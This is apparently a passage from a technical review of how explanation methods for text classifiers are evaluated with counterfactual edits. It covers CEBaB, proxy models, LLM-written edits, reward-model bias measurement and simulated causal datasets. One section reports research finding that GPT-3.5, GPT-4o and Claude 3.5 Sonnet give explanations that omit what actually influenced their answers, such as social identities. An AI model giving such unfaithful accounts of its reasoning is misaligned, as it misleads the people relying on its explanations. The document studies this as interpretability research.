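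### Methods that were not told the direction

Four of the methods do not take into account whether an edit makes the food better or worse. If such a method gives the same estimate for "food" in both cases, a cosine distance of 0.3 in one direction means 1.7 in the reverse, and the average is always 1. TCAV's estimates can vary from one review to another, but its cosine distance was between 1.00 and 1.02 for all four five-class models. Its internal direction also represents whether a review expresses an opinion about the food, not whether that opinion is good, so this version of TCAV could hardly provide the estimates the test required.

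INLP and CausaLM can only remove a concept, which corresponds to changing its label to "unknown". Wu and colleagues describe the published scores as averages over changes in every direction. If the test pairs have the same proportions as the full dataset, only about 30% of the changes turn a label to "unknown".

Another 39% are between positive and negative. Removing praise for the food moves the rating in the same direction as replacing it with criticism, but usually not as far. This may be why INLP does well on cosine distance and badly on norm difference. The remaining 30% start from "unknown", so there is nothing to remove. Scoring every method only on changes to "unknown" would be fairer to INLP and CausaLM, but the published tables do not report these changes separately.

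Toker and colleagues report order-faithfulness alongside the error. That measure would be fairer to methods with their own scales, but it would not help a method that cannot distinguish better food from worse.

The low scores are therefore a reason not to rely on these versions of TCAV and INLP to estimate how a particular edit would change a prediction, but they are not evidence that either method is useless for its intended purpose.

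### The model's effects and the diners' effects

Abraham and colleagues calculated the average effects on BERT's predicted star rating, which the table compares with the effects on human ratings.

| Aspect | Negative to positive: BERT | Negative to positive: people | Positive to unknown: BERT | Positive to unknown: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 | −0.82 | −1.02 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 | −0.45 | −0.53 |
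| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.23 | −0.47 |

Better service raises people's ratings by an average of 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42, so an explanation that gave the human figure would underestimate the effect on BERT by 0.44 stars. Removing praise for the noise level changes BERT's ratings only half as much as people's. The two sets of averages may cover different reviews, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

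Abraham and colleagues take the overall similarity as a sign that BERT has learned the real-world effects. The similarity also makes BERT a less demanding test of explanations. When the food, service, ambiance or noise goes from negative to positive, the four effects have the same order for BERT as for people, so someone who had never seen the model could guess that order from knowing what diners care about.

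Two further baselines from Wu and colleagues support this concern. One always predicts the model's average effect for a given change, calculated from the crowdworkers' edits in the training set. The other ignores the model and uses the average change in the human ratings. For BERT, their L2 distances were 0.80 and 0.81, and both had a cosine distance of 0.69. CEBaB scores therefore hardly distinguished an explanation of the model from a description of how people rated the reviews. A classifier trained to overreact to comments about noise, for example, would separate the two baselines better. Goyal and colleagues used a similar approach when they trained a network on images with a misleading link between colour and orientation.

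### Training a proxy on edits

Wu and colleagues trained a **Causal Proxy Model** on the edit pairs in CEBaB's training set, which none of the methods described so far had learned from. It is a copy of the explained model that also learns to predict how an edit would change the explained model's output.

The simpler version works as follows:

1. The proxy starts with the same weights as the explained model.
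2. When it reads an ordinary review, it learns to give the same output as the explained model.
3. When it reads a review followed by a special marker, such as one for "food: negative", it learns to give the output that the explained model gives for the crowdworker's edit.
4. To explain a new review, the researchers add the marker and subtract the explained model's output on the review. They no longer need an edited text.

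In the other version, the proxy has a separate block of numbers for each aspect. To make the food negative, the researchers replace the food block with the one the proxy computes for a different review with bad food. The proxy is still trained to predict the explained model's output on the crowdworker's edit. Since the change reaches the proxy only through the new block, the proxy has to learn to store information about the food there.

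This works reasonably well. For RoBERTa, the L2 distance was 0.47, compared with 0.72 when the new block came from a random review instead of one with the right label. But the method doesn't fully separate the aspects. When Wu and colleagues used it to make BERT's predictions less dependent on food, the correlation between the predictions and the food labels fell by 57.5%, and the correlations for other aspects also changed.

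They trained each proxy once on human edits and once on sampled matches, which are other reviews with the right labels, as in Approx. For BERT, the simpler version had the following errors:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled matches | 74,574 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Human edits | 19,684 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Best earlier score on each measure | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

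Human edits gave much better results with about a quarter as many pairs. (Wu and colleagues count each pair in both directions, but their training pairs still slightly outnumber the pairs Abraham and colleagues report for the whole dataset, so the two groups must have counted differently.) Simply adding the edited texts to S-Learner's training data barely helped, reducing its L2 distance from 0.74 to 0.73. The proxies seem to benefit from learning what happens to a particular review when one aspect changes.

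Sampled matches are easier to obtain than human-written edits, and the proxies trained on them still beat all the earlier methods. But this version still relies partly on human edits, because the researchers decided when to stop training based on the cosine distance on CEBaB's development set. For the version with separate blocks, they also appear to have used test-set scores to choose the blocks' location and size, which probably inflates its results slightly.

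The proxies classify reviews about as well as the original models, so a company could use a proxy instead of the original. The explanations then become more accurate, because the proxy no longer has to match another model. For the RoBERTa proxy with separate blocks, the L2 distance fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

Wu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-3 to write a new edit for each test review, then ran the model being explained on it. The prompt contained six human edits with the same goal. For RoBERTa, this method did about as well as the proxy with separate blocks (an L2 distance of 0.48 against 0.47), and for the LSTM it did better (0.49 against 0.54).

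GPT-3 did much worse when the examples in its prompt were sampled matches. GPT-3's L2 distance for the LSTM rose to 0.76. When it had to add praise for the service to a disappointed review of a celebrity chef's restaurant, it wrote "The service was amazing and the food was alright." The new text has suitable aspect labels but loses almost everything else in the review, including the disappointment. GPT-3 had copied the pattern in its examples, which were pairs of unrelated reviews.

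### Writing an edit or finding a match

A Causal Proxy Model has to be trained separately for each model it is used to explain. Gat and colleagues wanted methods that work for any model, and compared two ways to replace the crowdworker's edit, either having a language model write one or finding an existing review to use instead.

They used three generators. One was T5-base, a fairly small language model they trained on CEBaB's original reviews and human edits. The other two were ChatGPT, prompted either with three example edits (few-shot) or with only an instruction (zero-shot).

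For matching, they trained a text encoder, which turns each review into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two reviews are. Ordinary similarity is not good enough, because the most similar review may differ in the wrong aspect. Suppose the goal is to make the service positive in the lobster review. The encoder learns to rank other texts in this order, from most to least similar:

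1. An edit by ChatGPT with the right change, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."
2. A different review with the right labels, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service."
3. An edit that changes the wrong aspect, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter."
4. A different review with the wrong labels, such as "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food."

At test time, the method considers only candidates that already have the new value for the target aspect, and picks the most similar one. ChatGPT is needed only for training.

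The explained models were DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of Llama 2, a larger language model that rated the reviews without special training. The table gives the average error over these five models, the three distances and all 24 possible concept changes. Each change counts equally, regardless of how many pairs it has.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
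| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Standard sentence similarity | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits performed far better than any matching method. The best matching method performed closer to random choice than to the weakest generator. The ranking was similar when Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets edited by GPT-4.

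Approx may have had a slight advantage in this test. The four aspects have 81 possible combinations of labels, but only about 730 reviews were available as candidates. When no candidate has the right combination, Approx gives no estimate, whereas the other matching methods always give one.

The main problem for matching is probably the small number of candidates. When the researchers added the crowdworkers' own edits of the test reviews to the candidates, the error of learned matching fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This test is unrealistic because the candidates included the right answer, but it shows that the encoder usually selects a good edit when one is available. With only ordinary candidates, an encoder trained without ChatGPT's edits had almost the same error as one trained with them.

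Explaining 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds with learned matching, 84 seconds with T5 and 245 seconds with ChatGPT. The difference in speed matters when explaining a model's behaviour on millions of texts, but much less when investigating a single decision.

### Why averaging helps

Using ten substitute texts instead of one reduced the error of every method, because much of what is unusual about each text averages out. Ten random reviews had a lower error (0.54) than one review that Approx had matched on all the other aspects (0.58). Averaging also halved the lead of learned matching over Approx, from 0.06 to 0.03. A good part of the apparent benefit of choosing better matches therefore comes from reduced noise, and a fair comparison should use the same number of texts for every method.

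Using more matches doesn't always reduce the error, because each additional match is less similar to the original. For learned matching, the error was lowest at around 20 matches, and with 100 it was as high as with one. A generator doesn't run out of candidates, but its edits may all follow the same patterns. ChatGPT improved less than T5 did, perhaps because its ten versions were more alike.

### Learning from the same crowdworkers

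In both studies, the best methods had learned from CEBaB's human edits. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, so T5 can learn their habits, such as adding "At least the food was good" to a negative review. This lowers its error even if real diners write differently.

The zero-shot results limit how much this can explain. ChatGPT had no human edits in its prompt and still reached 0.32, compared with 0.28 for T5 and 0.58 for Approx. Most of the improvement over matching therefore does not require training on the workers' edits. But ChatGPT followed much the same instruction as the workers, to change one aspect and leave the rest alone. If that instruction produces texts that differ from what diners would have written, ChatGPT and the workers may make the same mistakes, and CEBaB cannot detect them.

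Human edits made a larger difference for the Causal Proxy Models, reducing the L2 distance for BERT from 0.63 to 0.45. Some of this improvement surely comes from better training pairs, since an edit keeps the restaurant, dishes and style of the original, while a sampled match changes all of them. The rest may come from the proxies learning the workers' habits. Testing the same proxies on edits by people from a different pool would help separate the two effects.

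Even the matching results may depend on the workers' edits. Gat and colleagues describe their candidates as original reviews but took them from CEBaB's exclusive training set, which probably consists mostly of edits.

### Where the scores stand

The results for BERT can be put side by side, with "ten" meaning an average over ten texts:

| Method | Trained on human edits? | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
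|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | No | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | No | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Learned matching, ten | No | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Causal Proxy Model, sampled matches | No | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Causal Proxy Model, human edits | Yes | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT zero-shot, ten | No | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| T5, ten | Yes | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The research groups trained their own methods and averaged over the concept changes differently, so differences of a few hundredths between scores mean little. Larger differences are probably reliable, because Approx scored almost the same in the tests by Gat and colleagues (0.81, 0.58 and 0.45) as in the original tests.

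The lowest errors date from 2023, and both T5-base and that version of ChatGPT are now far behind the best language models. Recent work has used CEBaB for other purposes or moved to other data. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), for example, uses CEBaB's labelled reviews to predict the star rating from the four aspects. Toker and colleagues test explanation methods on their own simulated data, where the methods rank differently.

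A current language model might write better edits than T5 without scoring much better, because differences between crowdworkers limit how low the error can go. With a single edit, T5's L2 distance for BERT is 0.42. If two workers' edits also differ by about that much on average, no explanation could get below 0.21, and the 0.36 that T5 reached with ten edits might already be near the limit.

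## Edits written by language models

A language model can write thousands of edits in a day, including several for the same goal, which crowdworkers rarely provided. The model's writing habits then become part of the ground truth, as the crowdworkers' habits did in CEBaB. Researchers have used such edits to build a new dataset, check the reasons models give for their own answers, and measure what reward models respond to.

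### Tweets rewritten by GPT-4

Gat and colleagues wanted to repeat their CEBaB comparison on another dataset but knew of none of similar quality, so they had GPT-4 make one. They started from 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism or Hillary Clinton. People had already labelled each tweet's stance on its subject as supportive, opposed or neutral.

The concepts to edit were the writer's age (teenager, elder or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown). The construction had three steps:

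1. The researchers left 30% of the tweets unchanged, with all three concepts unknown. For each of the others, they chose values for two of the concepts, and GPT-4 rewrote the tweet to sound as if such a person had written it.
2. They chose the values so that they correlated with the stance. About two thirds of the farmers' tweets opposed their subject, compared with a quarter of the professors'.
3. For each of the 500 test tweets, GPT-4 wrote six edits, changing each concept to both of its other values.

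One tweet in the voice of a teenage girl begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism" and mentions her stepmom. To make the writer a farmer, GPT-4 placed her "out in the fields", but it also replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and "stepmom" with "ma". The new version sounds more rural and less like a teenager, although only the job was supposed to change. Gat and colleagues do not report any human check of the edits, so it is unknown how common such side effects are.

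GPT-4 also labelled the stance of the rewritten tweets. It called 65% of them neutral, while people had called 26% of the originals neutral. The two sets of labels agree on 55% of the tweets. Either the rewriting blurred the writers' opinions or GPT-4 chooses "neutral" more readily than people do. Having GPT-4 label the original tweets too would show which. Reference effects do not depend on these labels, but they would be wrong if the edits weakened the stance as well as changing the writer.

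The researchers explained two classifiers, a DistilBERT model trained on the human labels and a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-4's labels. The DistilBERT model learned the planted link between writer and stance, so the writer's job, age and gender clearly affected its predictions. They affected the RoBERTa model's predictions much less. Matching was harder than on CEBaB because the candidates for each test tweet were always about different subjects.

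The table compares average errors on both datasets, with ten substitute texts per estimate. The figures for tweets are averages of the published distances for the two classifiers.

| Source of the substitute texts | CEBaB | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Learned matching | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Approx | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Standard sentence similarity | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Random text with the new value | 0.54 | 0.63 |

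The methods rank in the same order on both. (The published overall average for Approx on the tweets, 0.66, would put it level with random choice, but the individual figures average 0.62.) ChatGPT's lead is weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT received almost the same prompt as GPT-4 and comes from the same company. If both models make farmers say "ma", ChatGPT scores higher for reproducing a pattern in GPT-4's writing. Gat and colleagues mention this problem briefly. It affects the comparison between matching methods less, since they all choose from the same candidates, but those methods' scores are only a few hundredths apart.

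Even with this advantage, ChatGPT often got the direction of the effect wrong. For the RoBERTa classifier, ChatGPT's cosine distance was 0.74 with one edit and 0.68 with ten, where 1 means no relation. The writer's traits barely affect this classifier, so incidental differences in wording probably account for much of each measured effect.

### Comparing a model's answers with its stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used machine-written edits to test whether such explanations mention what influenced the answer. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses and never gave gender as a reason. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the other candidate's age and skills, it still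 chose the woman 70% of the time.

Their general method uses GPT-4o as an assistant, so nobody has to name the concepts beforehand:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives.
2. For each concept, it rewrites the question with a different value, or removes the information and leaves the rest alone.
3. The explained model answers every version 50 times.
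4. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and decides which concepts each one presents as a reason for the answer.

The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after it:

effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln [P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original)]

The sum is over the possible answers, and a concept's effect is the average over its edits. If a model divides its answers 90% to 10% on the original question and 50% to 50% on the edited one, the edit's effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. An edit that leaves the split unchanged has an effect of 0. Unlike the ICaCE, this measure doesn't show which way the answers shifted.

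Raw counts from 50 responses are too unreliable for this formula. If an answer never appears for the original question but appears once after the edit, the estimated effect is infinite. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the responses for the whole dataset. In this model, each edit has a coefficient for how far it shifts the odds of each answer. They assume that the coefficients for similar concepts come from a normal distribution with the same spread.

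If edits to people's identities strongly affect the answers to most questions, the estimated spread is large, and the statistical model shrinks another large effect only slightly. If these edits rarely matter, it pulls an unusual result towards zero. The distribution is centred on zero because gender might favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another. The questions therefore share information about the size of the effects but not their direction. Sharing this information makes small samples more useful, but it can understate the effect of a concept that matters much more than others in its category. The categories are also broad. For one dataset, the researchers merged 40 categories proposed by GPT-4o into three.

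The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them, within a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the model most, and negative if they mostly cite the ones that influence it least. A question often has fewer than ten concepts, so the researchers again pooled information across questions to estimate these correlations.

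### Hidden reasons in BBQ and MedQA

Matton and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of two datasets, BBQ and MedQA. BBQ tests for social bias, and the questions in the version they used ask the model to choose between two people, usually with little evidence. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

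| Explained model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap so much that 30 questions can hardly establish a ranking. To check the method, they looked at five BBQ questions with a fairly clear answer, such as which of two people stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on these.

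The individual questions are more informative than the averages. One describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually declined to choose and picked the woman 8% of the time. When an edit removed race and gender, it picked the person asking about prices 95% of the time. It never gave the people's identities as a reason in its explanations. Matton and colleagues found this pattern in many questions and attribute it to safety training that makes models avoid judgements about social groups. When an edit swapped the two identities, GPT-4o also became more likely to pick the person asking about prices, who was now a Black man.

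In this example, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race but also changed gender, so the researchers renamed the concept "social identities". The result still shows that the explanations left out something important, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from race.

On MedQA, the researchers only removed information, because they could not easily judge whether a new clinical value was plausible or important. One question describes a 19-year-old patient with anorexia who denies being underweight and refuses food. Removing the statement that she was alert and oriented had by far the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned that statement. They always mentioned her vital signs, whose removal had an effect of 0.07.

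They also always mentioned the anorexia, for which the measured effect was only 0.04. This explanation is probably not false, because a model can still infer anorexia from the patient's refusal of meals and her remarks about her weight after the word "anorexic" is deleted. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can penalise a correct explanation in this way, and suggest editing related concepts together. Replacing a value causes less trouble than deleting it, since the new value specifies what the model should assume.

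The researchers read 50 edits from each dataset and found errors in 6% of the BBQ edits and 10% of the MedQA edits. Some edits changed a concept in one place but not in another, and others also changed a second concept. Because the sample was small, the MedQA result is compatible with a true error rate between about 3% and 22%. They checked only for coherence and changes to the listed concepts, so an edit that also made the writing more polished would have passed.

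### Rewriting twice

Language models often polish text when asked to edit something else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only one attribute. They were studying reward models, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training language models. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, any rewrite of a badly typed text will raise its score, whatever attribute the edit was meant to change.

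Averaging over more texts does not remove this error. Reber and colleagues instead compare two rewritten texts:

1. Start with a text that has the attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Have a language model rewrite it without the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
4. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second, and average over many texts.

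For texts that lack the attribute, the procedure adds it and then removes it again, and the subtraction runs the other way.

They tested this with whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Restoring "It was" left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that an initial vowel lowers the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero.

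The correction works under two assumptions. Let a(1) and a(0) be the parts of the score that depend on having or lacking the attribute, and let e be the part that depends on things a rewrite may disturb, such as spelling. The three scores are then:

- original: a(1) + e₀
- first rewrite: a(0) + e₁
- second rewrite: a(1) + e₂

The second rewrite minus the first is a(1) − a(0) + (e₂ − e₁). If e₁ and e₂ have the same average, the last term averages to zero over many texts, leaving the true effect. Comparing the original with the first rewrite replaces that term with e₀ − e₁, which does not average to zero if rewriting improves the spelling.

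The equal averages follow from the assumption that stray changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for spelling, but if a model makes reviews angrier whenever it makes them negative, the anger does not cancel. Changes that build up with each rewrite are also a problem. A model that shortens every text by 10% turns 100 words into 90 and then 81, so the two rewrites still differ in length.

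The other assumption is that the score is the sum of its two parts. If typos lower the score more in a positive review than in a negative one, comparing two clean texts gives the effect of sentiment in clean texts, which differs from its effect in the originals. Reber and colleagues present their theorem as proof only that the method can work under some conditions.

In the vowel experiment, they added more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing average scores and comparing with a single rewrite both gave a growing estimate of the effect, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also measured how length affected a sentiment classifier, expecting an effect near zero. Both kinds of rewriting gave estimates close to zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted as they strengthened the correlation between length and sentiment in the data.

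On widely used reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mostly an artefact of how people measured it. A reward model designed to correct such biases in an earlier one improved on it less than the simple comparison implied.

The same idea could improve reference effects for testing explanations. CEBaB already contains some pairs in which both texts are edits of the same review, and any editing habit that affects both equally cancels out. But the double rewrite relies on averaging, so it suits the average effect (CaCE) better than the effect on one review. For a single review, e₂ − e₁ can be far from zero, and neither rewrite is the text the explanation was about.

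### Human and machine edits compared

On CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits predicted the effects of the crowdworkers' edits fairly well, so the two are similar, but this doesn't show which are better. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) compare human and model edits more directly in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, though only as training data. They trained classifiers on original texts plus label-changing edits by either people or OLMo2-7B, a small open language model. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent, including results for two of the six ways they guided the model's editing. For the sentence pairs, which test natural language inference, the edits change the hypothesis.

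| Edits added to the training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited by people | Sentence pairs, original | Sentence pairs, edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 50 | 41 | 34 |
| Human | 93 | 91 | 58 | 57 |
| Machine, told which words matter (LIME) | 91 | 91 | 39 | 36 |
| Machine, told the classifier's confidence | 88 | 71 | 44 | 37 |

Wang and colleagues call the advantage of human edits marginal. That is fair for film reviews, when human edits are compared with the best machine edits, but not for the sentence pairs. There, human edits raised accuracy on the original test items by 17 percentage points, and the best machine edits raised it by only 3. The human-edited test items may favour training on human edits, but the original items do not. Changing a few adjectives is often enough to reverse a film review, while an edit for inference has to change the logical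 relation between two sentences.

A stronger model might well close this gap, although in the CoBe test, edits that require counterfactual reasoning were still hard for the leading models of early 2026. Either way, how useful an edit is for training is a poor guide to how good it is as a reference, because an edit that changes the label can teach a classifier a lot about sentiment without isolating any one concept.

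### Whether a model can check an edit

An edit can be fluent and still fail as a counterfactual. In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) required a counterfactual to change the classification with a minimal edit. They found that language models given simple prompts wrote high-quality text but struggled to meet these requirements.

Wang and colleagues address this with a loop called iFlip. A language model proposes an edit, and the classifier being explained labels it. If the label is not the target, the language model receives feedback and tries again, and the loop stops at the first success. On news articles, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 changed the label 42% of the time with a single simple prompt and 90% of the time with iFlip and written feedback. The edits became less similar to the originals, with the similarity score falling from 0.71 to 0.53. Much of the improvement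 seems to come from trying repeatedly, because with OLMo2-7B on the same task, the loop succeeded 74% of the time without feedback, about as often as with written feedback.

This check is useful for finding a text that changes a model's decision, but it would bias a reference effect. Suppose that making the service worse changes a classifier's verdict in half of all well-written edits. With up to six independent attempts per review, the loop would find a verdict-changing edit 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98% of the time, so the measured effect would be nearly twice the true one. A check for reference edits must not use the explained model, just as the editors of the contrast sets did not. It has to test whether the right concept changed and the others stayed the same.

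Using language models to judge edits has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had three people and three language models rate edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. Both groups rated iFlip above two simpler methods, and the agreement between people and models was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. But ten articles is a very small sample, and the raters judged how well an edit explains the classifier's decision and how realistic it is, not whether only one concept changed. The models' ratings of realism also agreed much less with each other (0.40) than the people's did (0.87).

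Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each of its own edits was coherent. They did not use its answers because it rarely flagged a problem and sometimes flagged edits that were fine.

Separate concept classifiers look more promising. To train their matching method, Gat and colleagues used small RoBERTa models to label the food, service, ambiance and noise in ChatGPT's edits, and discarded edits that changed the wrong aspect. Without this filter, the method handled faulty edits less well, and its L2 distance rose from 0.70 to 0.77 in a test that included such edits among the candidates. Labels from ChatGPT worked about as well as human labels for training the method. Such a filter could have caught some of the problems in CEBaB, where some edits praised the food but still carried a negative food label.

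A concept classifier can only find changes in the concepts it was trained to recognize. Rewriting a text to change an attribute, then rewriting it again to restore that attribute, can reveal other changes without a list of possible side effects, because the text's score should return to its original value. When Reber and colleagues did this with the sentiment of chatbot responses, the scores from a reward model shifted noticeably, which showed that the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment. But an edit that changes nothing would also pass this test, as would one that adds anger in the first rewrite and removes it in the second, so the test can only supplement a check of the concept labels.

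## Counterfactuals generated from a simulated causal model

Every check on an edit is limited because nobody knows what the text would have been if the concept had been different. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing the people as well as the texts. In their datasets, a set of equations generates a fictional nurse, patient or job applicant, and the language model GPT-4o writes a text for each one. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

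### From equations to an interview

One of the three datasets consists of interviews between a nurse and someone from human resources (HR). The explained model reads an interview and predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. The construction works as follows:

1. The researchers decide which concepts influence which, and write an equation for each concept. Nearly every equation includes random noise.
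2. They draw the concepts that nothing else influences (gender, age and race), then calculate the others in order, recording all the noise.
3. They draw a template, which has an opening, one question per concept and a closing, and a persona, which consists of three "fun facts" about the nurse.
4. GPT-4o receives the concept values, the template and the persona, and writes the interview. It does not see the equations.

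A counterfactual follows Pearl's three steps, but abduction requires no guesswork because the noise is on record.

In Toker and colleagues' example, James is a 43-year-old African American man who has been a nurse for 10 years. He is a licensed practical nurse (LPN), works in psychiatry and counts as experienced staff. The equations use numbers for all of these: G = 1 for male and 0 for female, age A = 1, race R = 0 and years of experience T = 1. The table shows what happens when G changes to 0. The noise values are illustrative, but they reproduce the concept values in the example. Each result is rounded to the nearest whole number within the allowed range.

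| Concept | Equation | Noise | James | As a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (L) | 0.3G + 0.3R + 0.2A + noise | −0.1 | 0.4 → 0 (LPN) | 0.1 → 0 (LPN) |
| Department (D) | 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + noise | 0.8 | 1.7 → 2 (psychiatry) | 1.2 → 1 (intensive care) |
| Seniority (S) | 0.4A + 0.1(G + R) + 0.3(T + L) + noise | 0 | 0.8 → 1 (experienced) | 0.7 → 1 (experienced) |
| Violence | 0.5(G + D) − 0.2(A + R + L + T + S) + 0.8 + noise | 0.4 | 2.1 → 2 (physical) | 1.1 → 1 (verbal) |

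Changing the gender also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. With this noise, the outcome changes because of the move. A woman who had stayed in psychiatry would score 1.6, which still rounds to physical violence.

A human editor could not have known about the move from the text. Because James works in psychiatry, his department noise must have been between 0.6 and 1.6, but its exact value is unknown. If it was below 1.1, the female nurse would work in intensive care, and if it was above 1.1, she would work in psychiatry. The noise has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so within that range the chances are about 84% for intensive care and 16% for psychiatry.

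GPT-4o then writes the second interview from the new values. The interviews do not mention violence, and the reference effect depends only on the explained model's outputs, not on the simulated outcome. Unlike a CEBaB pair, which differs in one label, a pair like this one can differ in several concepts, so it measures the total effect of gender.

### Why the wording must not be random

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. If GPT-4o wrote this way, it would write two different interviews even for the same nurse. The difference between the male and female versions would then include random variation that no equation describes and nobody recorded. Toker and colleagues report that random sampling often produced an entirely new story when only one concept value had changed.

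They therefore set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word. On its own, this setting would produce only one text for each set of concept values, and the texts would be generic and repetitive. The templates and personas restore some variety. The dataset of job applications has 1,235 templates and 990 personas, so one set of concept values can produce about 1.2 million different texts. Both versions of a text use the same template and persona, which keeps the story similar.

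Temperature zero makes the wording repeatable, but changing a concept can still alter the rest of the text. When two words are almost equally likely early on, the change can switch which one the model picks, and the model then generates all the later text based on that word. In the example, the second interview drops the name James and his remark that he first trained for a higher licence, although his licence did not change.

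One printed pair of job applications was meant to differ only in the applicant's socioeconomic status, which changed from low to medium. But the new version also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not. A model that rates the new version higher may be responding to the leadership experience.

Toker and colleagues consider GPT-4o part of the simulated world, so by their definition the extra achievements belong to the effect of socioeconomic status. That is reasonable if GPT-4o regularly gives richer applicants better careers. If the achievements appeared by chance, they are noise that temperature zero makes repeatable. One pair is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Averaging over many personas and templates would largely remove this noise from the average effect (CaCE), but it would remain in the effect on a single text, and no explanation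 method could predict it. Even a perfect method would therefore have some error on this data, as it would on CEBaB.

### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Another option is to let the model choose words at random but record the randomness and reuse it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with the **Gumbel-max trick**. For each possible next word, the sampler draws a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability. It then picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly the probability the model gave it, and all the randomness is in numbers that can be stored.

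Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and the noise is 0.3 for "A" and 0.5 for "B". The sampler adds the noise to the log probabilities, which gives −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 for "A" and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 for "B", so it picks "A". If a change in the prompt raises the probability of "A" to 0.7, the totals with the same noise become −0.06 and −0.70, and the sampler picks "A" again. With new noise, it would pick "B" 30% of the time.

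In general, the sampler switches to another word only if that word has gained probability relative to the original one. Chatzi and colleagues call this **counterfactual stability**. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the stored noise, the next sentence keeps its form and becomes "It is the color of lavender." Without the stored noise, the model continues with a different sentence.

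The method needs little memory because it stores the state of the random number generator at each step instead of the noise itself. Restarting from the same random seed is not enough if the altered text already contains part of the answer, because the random numbers then no longer line up with the original words. Stored noise can also become misaligned because it belongs to a position in the text. If the new version needs an extra word near the beginning, the later words are no longer generated with the noise that produced their counterparts.

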